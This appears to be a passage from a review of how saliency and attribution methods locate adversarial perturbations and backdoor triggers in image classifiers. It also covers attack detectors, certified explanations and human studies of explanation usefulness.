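Guided backpropagation's lead over gradient saliency on adversarial attacks partly carries over to backdoors. Guided backpropagation had the higher overlap on 21 of the 24 backdoored VGG16 and ResNet-50 networks, with one tie, but on only one of the 12 AlexNets. When Hoedt and colleagues used superpixels on adversarial images, its lead was also smallest on AlexNet among these three networks. Gradient saliency was better for recovery on the VGG16 and ResNet-50 networks with eight triggers, where it restored the correct class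 in 80% of cases on average, compared with 69% for guided backpropagation.

LIME ranked first on attacked photographs, but that result does not generally extend to backdoor triggers. With eight triggers per network, LIME had the best overlap of the three explainers on only three of the 18 networks, and in all three the triggers differed in colour. This fits the adversarial results, where LIME did best with segments that followed the image's colours. Such a segmentation can easily isolate a plain coloured square, but it may split a patterned or irregular trigger across several segments or group it with part of the background.

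All three kinds of test need a position control. A map that always marked the bottom right corner would do very well on half of the 36 backdoored networks. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that attribution methods often struggle to beat trivial baselines in other tests too. The localised test by Göpfert and colleagues has less of this problem because the attacked regions vary, but it would still be worth scoring a fixed central spot as a baseline on the successful attacks.

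An explainer's success at finding one kind of planted cause is a poor guide to its success with another. On ResNet-50, gradient saliency gave adversarial patches of 16 by 16 pixels almost exactly the share of importance expected from their area. On the backdoored ResNet-50 with a 20 by 20 trigger at random positions, its boxes had an average overlap of 0.27 with the trigger, whereas random boxes of the same size would have had almost none. The scores are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. Backdoor training may change the weights so that the network's output becomes unusually sensitive to the trigger's pixels, which an attack on a fixed network cannot do.

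## Finding an attack whose location is unknown

In the localised test, the experimenter knows that the photograph contains an attack, where it is and how large it is, but someone who receives a suspicious photograph knows none of this. An explainer produces a map with bright areas whether or not anyone has tampered with the photograph, and a rule that marks the top 5% of pixels also marks 5% of a clean one.

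To be useful, the map of an attacked image has to differ from the maps of clean images in a way that a person or a program can recognise without seeing the original. A faint perturbation over the whole image has no particular location, so the map can at best show that the image was attacked. If the attack is a visible patch, a program could in principle find it and remove it.

### Maps under whole-image attacks

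In the VGG16 experiments in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, the standard explainers' maps looked the same before and after FGSM, BIM and C&W attacks on the whole image. Because the maps stayed the same, they cannot explain why the network's prediction changed, though the fact that they still locate the object could be considered a strength.

The paper's own method relies on differences in value between guided maps for different classes. On photographs containing objects of several classes, the average values of two maps differed by up to about 80%. Readers normally cannot see these differences because researchers rescale each map to the full range of colours before printing it.

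The method therefore computes guided maps for two classes, k and m, divides each by the sum of its values, and keeps only the positive differences:

D = max(0, sₖ/Σsₖ − sₘ/Σsₘ)

Suppose the guided maps of four pixels are (0, 2, 4, 4) for the wrong class and (0, 3, 4, 1) for the original class. Dividing each map by its sum, 10 and 8, gives (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.375, 0.5, 0.125). Both maps mark the last three pixels, but subtracting the original class's map from the wrong class's leaves a positive value only at the fourth. The method does this separately for red, green and blue. If it used a single sum for all three, a class that depended little on red could lose all its red pixels in the subtraction.

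In a clean photograph of a sheepdog, the new map highlighted the dog's head. After the attacks, it highlighted the background and parts of the body. In a photograph of a vulture, it highlighted the head when an attack failed and the wings when an attack made the network predict "kite".

The researchers also tested whether the marked pixels mattered. They took images attacked with C&W, disturbed the pixels that each map ranked highest, and measured how often VGG16 returned to the correct class. Accuracy recovered more with the new maps than with the others, although disturbing too many pixels also destroyed the object. C&W makes its perturbation as small as it can, so disturbing almost any pixels may undo some attacks. Therefore, only the extra recovery with the new maps, compared with the others, is evidence that they are better at finding the pixels that matter.

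A person with a suspicious photograph would have trouble using this method because they don't know the original class, although the network's second choice is a reasonable guess. The subtraction also leaves something bright even for a clean image, because each normalised map adds up to 1, so the difference between two different maps is positive somewhere. The person would have to decide whether it is suspicious for the network's evidence to be on the vulture's wings.

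Maps also respond differently to different attacks. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, used guided maps and Grad-CAM on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to compare PGD with an attack that changes a few pixels strongly. After the few-pixel attack, the maps for the wrong class moved either towards the changed pixels or away from them, while the maps for the true class hardly changed. PGD left the guided maps centred on roughly the same area but spread the importance more thinly around it. Kotyan and Vargas judged this by eye. If their description is right, a bright spot doesn't reliably show where the image was changed, even when only a few pixels were, because those pixels may be where the map is dark.

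Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, measured the maps instead. They attacked 189 ImageNet photographs on EfficientNetV2B0, a convolutional network, without choosing a target class. Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under FGSM and to 45.50% under BIM. For each map, they took the top 15% of pixels and computed the Jaccard index with the outline of the object, which they had obtained from a segmentation model and checked by hand:

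| Images | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.83% | 34.66% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 19.63% | 33.67% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 19.46% | 32.75% | 24.63% |

The averages cover all 189 photographs, including those on which the attack failed. BIM reduced the number of correct predictions by about 84. If the whole fall in Grad-CAM's overlap came from those 84 photographs, their overlap fell by about 4.3 percentage points on average, which is still small. This result shows that overlap with the object is a poor way to detect an attack. The maps may still have changed in ways that overlap doesn't measure, since a map can move from a bird's head to its wing without changing its overlap with the bird.

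### Detectors that use attribution statistics

A program can compare numbers that a person would never notice in a picture. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used leave-one-out attribution, which sets one pixel value at a time to a reference such as zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

φᵢ = p(x) − p(x without value i)

On CIFAR-10 images attacked with C&W, the values of these attributions were more spread out than on clean images. The simplest version of the detector measures this spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flags an image if the range exceeds a threshold. Shuffling the pixels of the map wouldn't change the range, so this version can detect an attack but can't show where it is.

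Yang and colleagues suggested that attacks push images into unstable areas near the boundary between two classes. Low confidence alone may explain part of the effect. With two classes, the probability p changes with the difference between the logits at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The same small change in the logits therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. A clean but ambiguous photograph could also be flagged as adversarial for this reason.

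This would fit another of their findings, that the simple detector does badly when the attacker continues until the network is confident in the wrong class. They found that neurons in the middle layers still showed signs of uncertainty about such images. ML-LOO therefore also computes the spread of the attributions for many of these neurons and combines the results with a logistic regression. For each attack, the detector was trained on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images. It did better than several earlier detectors on handwritten digits and on CIFAR pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Such small pictures require a moderate amount of computation, because a colour picture has only 3,072 values to leave out in turn. A 224 by 224 colour photograph would need 150,528 masked copies.

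A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones, so *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) sets its thresholds using only clean images. It adds random noise to an image, measures how much the logits and the integrated gradients change, and rejects the image if either change is on the wrong side of its threshold.

Bhusal and colleagues argue that noise affects attacked handwritten digits more than clean ones, but clean photographs more than attacked ones. In their account, clean photographs lie close to a class boundary, so noise easily disturbs them, while attacked photographs lie far from anything in the training data. Applying thresholds set on one kind of image to the other might therefore reject clean images instead of attacked ones.

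ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a useless detector scores 0.5. Against FGSM, PGD, BIM and C&W, PASA's average ROC-AUC was higher than those of earlier detectors that also learned only from clean images, by 14% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet. PASA uses logits and attributions together, so these gains don't show how much the explainer contributes.

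A detector may not need an explainer, or even the network under attack. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics directly from each image. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, two describe edges and texture, and the last measures how much the image differs from a set of clean ones. A small classifier then uses these statistics to label the image as clean or adversarial.

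When training and testing used the same kind of attack, accuracy was between 97.80% and 99.85%, depending on the attack and the classifier. When they used different kinds, it was between 86.17% and 99.6%. These figures are not comparable with PASA's, which use a different score and different images. But they show that perturbations leave traces in the pixels, so a detector that works on attribution maps may be indirectly picking up these traces, which are much simpler than a change in the network's reasoning.

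The 51 numbers describe the whole image, so this detector does not locate an attack either. One could compute them in small windows and look for an unusual window. For an attack on a patch of sky, that might work better than a saliency map, since noise in a smooth area changes the frequencies a lot. However, it would not show whether the noise affected the prediction.

### Locating visible patches

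Defences against visible patches have to find the patch, at least roughly, to remove it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, describe an early defence from 2018 that computes a saliency map and masks areas where large gradients are unusually dense. It reportedly kept VGG19's accuracy at 63% on ImageNet photographs attacked with patches of 42 by 42 pixels. However, accuracy on clean photographs fell by 12%, presumably because the mask also covered areas where their own large gradients were dense.

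The defence relies on gradients being large near a patch, but Karmon and colleagues found that gradient maps mostly missed patches of the same size on Inception v3. The networks and mapping methods differed, so both results can be correct. Together, they still make it risky to assume that any bright area in a gradient map is the patch.

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) added two steps to deal with this. It first computes a SmoothGrad map and replaces each value with the average over the surrounding 51 by 51 pixels. A lone pixel with a value of 10 in an otherwise dark area then drops to 10/2,601, or about 0.004, while a wide area with values around 0.5 stays at about 0.5. The defence then draws a box around the highest point of the averaged map, assuming that a patch produces a dense cluster of high values and ordinary features produce more scattered ones.

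The box may still contain an ordinary object, so the second step tests its contents. Jujutsu copies them into two other photographs, covering the regions that least affect the network's classification. If the network then gives both photographs the same class as the suspicious image, the defence raises an alarm. The attacks use universal patches, which an attacker optimises to work on almost any photograph. A piece of an ordinary photograph should rarely change the classification this way, but it sometimes does. When the box held a whole chihuahua, the network classified the other photograph as a chihuahua too.

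Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu on four datasets with patches that covered 5% to 7% of the image. It detected 95.93% of the attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.33% of the clean ones. It detected only 69.09% of the attacks that used the smallest patches on photographs of celebrities.

False alarms matter more outside a test, where attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 photographs contain a patch, these rates would give about 96 correct alarms and 3,300 false ones, so only one alarm in 36 would be real. To reduce false alarms, Jujutsu then masks the contents of the box, fills the gap using an image-generating network, and withdraws the alarm if the predicted class stays the same. When the mask covered the whole box, this lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.71% with almost no loss of detection, so about one alarm in eight would be real.

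On ImageNet, Jujutsu's complete procedure detected 96.89% of attacks with 1.74% false alarms. SentiNet, an earlier defence that also moves salient areas into other photographs, detected 73.04% with 7.66% false alarms. After Jujutsu filled in the box, the network classified 77.47% of the attacked images correctly.

Jujutsu has high detection rates but locates patches only roughly. Its box covers about 20% of the image, so even if it contains all of a patch that covers 5%, their Jaccard index is only 0.25. The transplant test also depends on the patch working elsewhere, so it would probably miss the localised perturbations of Göpfert and colleagues, which work on one image in one position. The basic version of Jujutsu assumes a single square or round patch with a target class, and Chen and colleagues had little success when they adapted it to untargeted attacks.

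*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that is applied to every image, without first deciding whether the image contains a patch. It uses CRAFT, an explainer that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns called concepts and ranks them by their influence on the prediction. For each of the top two concepts, the defence blurs the 5% of pixels where the concept is most active, so it blurs at most a tenth of the image.

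They tested this with ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and compared it with PatchCleanser, a defence that needs to know the patch size in advance. They used a version of PatchCleanser with fewer masks than usual. The columns for patches give accuracy on images that had fooled the undefended network:

| Defence | Clean images | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
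| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept masking, 5% of pixels | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Concept masking, 1% of pixels | 99.6% | 61.8% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The last row shows why not knowing the patch's size is a problem. Blurring too little leaves enough of the patch to fool the network, but blurring more removes parts of clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell to about 95.5% when the defence blurred 10% of the pixels for each concept. The drop at 5% may have been small partly because the task is easy, since a network that has to distinguish only ten classes can still recognise an object when part of it is blurred.

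These scores also do not require the blurred pixels to match the patch exactly, because a defence can succeed by covering enough of the patch. LIME's oversized boxes similarly removed backdoor triggers without fitting them closely. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may blur pixels next to the patch, and that the concepts may not represent the network's reasoning perfectly.

Defences that rely on spotting suspicious areas have failed against attackers who anticipate them, as Chiang and colleagues showed for the 2018 defence.

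### What certified methods guarantee

A certified method gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first such defence against patches, though it does not locate the patch. For each possible patch position, it lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from black to white and calculates the range of possible scores for each class. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no patch in that position can change the prediction.

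More recent work certifies explanations. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, run an explainer on 100 noisy copies of an image and record which pixels are among the top K% each time. A pixel is certified as important if statistical tests show that it would be in the top K% for more than 75% of all such noisy copies. The pixel then keeps this status for any perturbation of the original image whose Euclidean length is below

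R = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

That limit is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by one grey level gives a perturbation with a length of about 1.5. The localised perturbations that Ozbulak and colleagues computed for the centre of the image had an average length of 5.33. Raising the limit requires more noise, and with more noise, fewer pixels pass the test for most explainers.

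Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels in input-level maps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. LRP and RISE did best overall. RISE hides random areas of the image, much as LIME does, but LIME itself was not among the 12.

The guarantee is also nearly the opposite of what someone looking for an attack needs. It ensures that a small perturbation leaves the certified pixels of the map unchanged, which stops an attacker from rearranging the explanation of a correct prediction. But those pixels stay the same even when an attack changes the prediction, so they cannot reveal the attack.

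Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, provide a guarantee about location. They replace the single prediction with a vote. In their image experiments, a network classifies 10,000 copies of each image, each with a random 5% of its small squares visible, and the class with the most votes wins. The importance of square i is

αᵢ = (1/d) · P(the vote is for the winning class, given that square i is visible)

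where d is the number of squares. The explanation costs almost nothing extra, because it uses votes that the classifier has already collected.

To see why this exposes an attack, suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image is divided into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and each copy shows 13 of them. If an attacker changes five squares, only about 23% of the copies show any of those five, and the votes from the rest stay the same. To change the winner, the attacker has to gain many votes within that 23%, and each vote gained raises the importance of the altered squares visible in that copy. The unaltered squares in the copy gain importance too, but across all the copies these gains are spread over many more squares.

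The explanation reports the top 5% of squares. If an attack on at most T squares changes the predicted class, Wang and Jia can guarantee that the report includes at least a certain share of the altered ones. The table gives the average guaranteed share and the accuracy of the voting classifier on clean images:

| Dataset | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
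| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% | 72% |

Within these limits, the attacker may change the squares in any way, so the guarantee covers faint perturbations as well as visible patches. However, each prediction takes 10,000 runs of the network, and accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images is only 70%. The explanation applies to the voting classifier, so it would not show why an ordinary network misclassified the same photograph.

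The attacks are also small, covering only five squares, or 2% of the image. An attack on 6% of the image, about the size of the smallest regions that Reddy and Gujral attacked, would change at least 16 squares. The report contains about 13 squares, so most of them are unaltered even if it includes all five that were attacked.

Researchers can calculate the guaranteed share for images in a test set, but it depends on the votes for each image's clean version, so someone who has only a suspicious photograph cannot calculate it. The method will also report 13 squares for a photograph that nobody has attacked.

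## How to judge explanations when humans and networks disagree

A person still sees a dog in an attacked photograph of a dog, while the network predicts another class, such as "cat". A saliency map of the photograph should explain why the network predicted "cat", so we can't judge it by a person's reasons for seeing a dog. If the map highlights the dog's head, most people will find it sensible because they would look there themselves, but their agreement isn't evidence that the map explains the network's prediction.

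When a person and a network label the same image differently, they must be using different evidence or weighing the same evidence differently, at least for that image. A map that matches what a person would mark may therefore misrepresent how the network chose its label, so plausibility is not a substitute for faithfulness.

A plausible map can also be faithful. If a network recognises dogs by their heads, for example, a map that highlights the head is both. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) used an image generator to repaint the parts of a photograph that a map ranked highest, making them show the network's second choice of class, and then checked whether the network switched to that class. The resulting ranking of explainers matched people's preferences much better than rankings based on deleting or blurring pixels,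 and they concluded that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible. However, they used ordinary photographs, where the object is usually the reason for the prediction, and in an attacked image it may not be.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) turns the argument into a requirement called model relativism, under which a score should not always rank the same explanation highest when the network changes. Scores based on an object's outline fail this requirement because they rank the same map highest whether the network recognises huskies by their faces or by the snow behind them. Scores based on a localised attack come closer to meeting it, because the attacker computes the perturbation for a particular network and the test excludes images that fail to fool that network.

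### A map that still marks the dog

Suppose the perturbation covers the whole photograph and the map for "cat" still marks the dog. The explanation method may have failed, as guided backpropagation seems to when it produces the same map for every class. But the map may also be correct. The part of the perturbation on the dog may be what changes the classification, or the dog's fur and ears may support "cat" more than the lawn behind it does.

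An experimenter could separate these possibilities by measuring the "cat" logit with and without the dog, and with and without the perturbation. In an invented example, the logit is 0 for the clean background alone, 3 with the clean dog added, 1 with only the perturbation added, and 9 with both. The dog alone contributes 3 and the perturbation alone contributes 1, so the remaining 5 comes from their combination. A map that attributes much of the logit to the dog is then right, even though a person sees nothing cat-like about the dog.

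The effect of a real perturbation may depend on where it sits in the image. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested their attacks on two networks that they had not used to compute them. The attacks succeeded on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the classes and the type of image. When the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, the predictions changed on fewer than 1.5%. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same, but it moves the perturbation relative to the object and inverts its patterns, so either change could explain the drop.

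### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Whether the dog's pixels can support "cat" depends on what the network responds to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs, although people cannot make sense of them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so its value tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

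For example, suppose some measure of fine texture averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, and an attacker can shift it by 2 without visibly changing the picture. The measure helps tell the animals apart in clean photographs, but it averages −1.5 in attacked photographs of dogs, which is stronger evidence for "cat" than an ordinary photograph of a cat provides.

To test whether such patterns matter, Ilyas and colleagues attacked every image in a training set so that an ordinary network predicted a target class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on clean photographs with the correct labels:

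| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is the most striking result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call clean dogs cats, and its accuracy will be close to zero. The network must therefore have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and what it learned also holds for clean photographs. With random targets, the perturbations may carry a little information about visible features, so the middle row is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

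The result does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite attacks from which a new network learns nothing useful about clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. There may also be no sharp line between the patterns people use and the ones they don't. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones. For example, a faint texture might occur together with a snout, in which case the dog's own pixels would contribute to the prediction.

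*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether relying on such patterns is a mistake, and whether people would also use them if they could see them. The answer matters little for judging a map here, because "cat" is the wrong label for this photograph either way, and a faithful map has to show what led to that label.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a network relies on non-robust features, we can't expect an explanation of it to be both faithful and meaningful to people. They also warn that methods that make maps tidier, such as SmoothGrad, may hide features the network uses. Their conclusion seems too strong for an explanation that only gives a location. If the decisive texture lies on a dog's head, a map can mark the head, and anyone can understand that. But a reader would be wrong to assume from the map that the network used the head's shape.

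### Interference between features

Another possible cause lies inside the network. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 numbers. A layer can represent more features than it has numbers if each feature is a direction in the space of those numbers and the directions are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. Superposition causes interference, because activating one feature also partly activates others whose directions overlap with it.

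Suppose a network has four classes and a hidden layer of two numbers. The class directions are (1, 0) for truck, (0, 1) for car, (0.8, −0.6) for horse and (−0.6, 0.8) for ship. The hidden layer multiplies each direction by the amount of evidence for its class in the image, then adds the results. A class's score is the dot product of its direction and this sum.

| Evidence in the image | Truck | Car | Horse | Ship |
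|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Truck 1, ship 0.75 | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The second image contains more evidence for "truck" than for any other class and none for "car", but the network predicts "car". A faithful map for "car" would mark the pixels that contain the ship evidence. A person who searched those pixels for something car-like would find nothing and might blame the explainer.

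Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on a linear network of this kind. It changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (w_target − w_original)

where w is a class's direction. For an attack from truck to car in the example, this gives −1 for truck, +1 for car, −1.4 for horse and +1.4 for ship. The cheapest attack therefore changes the two unrelated classes more than the two it is about.

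In the small synthetic networks, the perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the direction the formula predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, so that the directions could all be at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on every other class with the effect predicted by the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two numbers and 0.16 with ten. But the network with two numbers classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% with ten, so the strongest support comes from a poor classifier. Strong weight decay, which also confines a network's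 internal activity to fewer dimensions, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) think that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden numbers. More superposition made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. For ResNet18, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the last stage, a clean image activated 126 features on average, and an image attacked with PGD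 activated 351.

If PGD works by slightly changing hundreds of features, no single feature causes the error. However, FGSM images activated only 128 features in that stage. Gorton and Lewis suggest that iterative attacks exploit interference in the deeper layers more effectively. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it makes that network more robust.

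The relabelling experiment fits both accounts, so it cannot settle the dispute. Gorton and Lewis propose that perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on clean images, so a network can still learn from them. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the attacked photograph of the dog now contains a pattern typical of cats. But if interference is the cause, the pattern may have as little to do with cats as the ship evidence had to do with cars.

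### Where, but not what

The region that an attribution map marks may have caused the error, meaning that restoring its clean pixels would correct it. This could be true whether the region contains a faint pattern typical of cats, a mixture of unrelated features, or something that exploits a weakness specific to one set of weights. The map can look the same in all three cases, so it can show which pixels to restore but not what the network detected in them.

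*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about ordinary images. A map can show that a network relies on an animal's ears, but not whether it relies on them being pointed or round.

Experiments with 1,150 online participants tested how much people can learn from explanation maps. The participants first saw images with the network's predictions, and most also saw maps. They then predicted the network's output for new images without maps. The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of those who trained without them.

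One network told huskies from wolves largely by the background. After three training rounds, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. For a network that distinguished two families of leaves, plain gradients scored 1.13 for usefulness, one of the two highest scores. But none of the six kinds of map helped people predict how ResNet-50 would classify kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused.

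Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the regions they marked looked alike in both classes. This is a correlation across three tasks, but it makes sense. A map that directs people to the snow is useful, but one that directs them to a fox's face doesn't help if both foxes have nearly the same face. An attacked image is the extreme case, because the marked region looks the same to a person before and after the attack.

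### How much people can see

That last step assumes that perturbations mean nothing to people, which is not quite true. Elsayed and colleagues tried to fool people as well as networks. They computed each perturbation on ten networks, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They also allowed changes of up to 32 grey levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes.

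In one condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of classes, they chose the class the perturbation was aimed at significantly more than half the time. Poor image quality cannot explain this, since it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was significant for quick answers but not for the slowest third.

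When the correct answer was available, the effect was uneven. The table gives the number of participants who were less accurate on attacked images than on each kind of control:

| Classes | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the perturbation flipped | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 | 22 | 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 | 23 | 32 |

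The flipped perturbation is the fairer control because it adds the same amount of noise. In about a third of the comparisons with it, the attacked images were no harder. When the researchers pooled all the trials, the difference was still significant for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that participants could work out the machine's wrong label for some adversarial images but not others, and were more accurate on the last trial than on the first. A person can guess the machine's answer without being fooled, since they can see a dog and still notice what might have misled the network.

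These results weaken the idea that people and networks use entirely different evidence, but they weaken the argument about plausibility much less. Given enough time, people generally still saw the original class in the pictures of Elsayed and colleagues, so they still disagreed with the networks. The perturbations were also stronger than most and were computed using ten networks. In one example, the picture looked less like the target class as Elsayed and colleagues used fewer networks. People can probably see even less of the target class in a picture made by a typical attack on one network.

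### Whether maps help people catch errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Some of the photographs had been adversarially attacked. All participants saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class. A control group saw maps from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

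A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third were PGD attacks of up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. The figures for attacked images are approximate, worked out from the published averages:

| Shown besides label and confidence | Attacked ImageNet photographs | Attacked dogs | Ordinary dogs, wrong label | Ordinary dogs, correct label |
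|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71 | 68 | 42 | 75 |
| Grad-CAM | 70 | 65 | 39 | 78 |
| Extremal perturbation | 75 | 59 | 32 | 79 |
| Most conspicuous object | 72 | 67 | 46 | 71 |
| Three similar training images | 75 | 58 | 33 | 80 |

When the network mislabeled a dog, it usually confused one breed with another. Extremal perturbation and the similar training images made people about four percentage points better at accepting correct labels but about nine points worse at rejecting wrong ones, so they mostly made people more willing to agree with the network. The same happened with adversarially attacked dog images. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body, which fits the wrong breed as well as the right one.

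Each figure for attacked images is based on roughly 300 judgements, so a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance. The conspicuous-object maps' lead over Grad-CAM is therefore not evidence that they are better. But Grad-CAM, which depends on the classifier, did not clearly help people more than maps made without it.

Overall accuracy was low. No group averaged more than 62% on dogs, while rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, since two thirds of the labels were wrong.

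The study also shows how plausibility can influence a test unnoticed. Nguyen and colleagues left out plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, a method related to LIME, because the maps looked too noisy to be useful in a pilot. That was reasonable in a study of usefulness, but we can't tell from it whether those maps were faithful.

Ratings of maps are even harder to interpret. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements they rated included that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of the map. The images were small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs; the table gives accuracy for CIFAR-10.

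| Network | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial training with internal smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% | 53.9% |

Trust rose by about one point while accuracy on clean images fell by about ten percentage points. More trust might still be reasonable because the adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better, but the maps do not show this resistance. The students probably preferred these maps because they were sparser and less noisy. The study did not measure whether the maps helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

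The same explainer produced all three kinds of map, so the improvement came from changing the network. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that explanations can become meaningful to people if training discourages the network from using non-robust features. This approach does not help someone who has to explain an existing network that still uses those features.

### Which test for which question

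There is still a strong case for testing explanations on people. As Colin and colleagues point out, a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. They also found that scores on the usual faithfulness test, which hides the highest-ranked pixels, did not predict how useful each kind of map was to people. The relation was, if anything, slightly negative. Measures of plausibility were not much better predictors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where a map's overlap with the box around the object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy.

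Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human ratings to measure faithfulness is compatible with this. Tests with people and tests on the network answer different questions:

| Test | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| People rate the map | Do they find it clear or convincing? |
| Compare the map with the object's outline | Does it mark what people regard as the object? |
| Hide or restore the marked pixels | Did those pixels affect this prediction? |
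| Attack one region or plant a trigger | Can the explainer find a cause whose location is known? |
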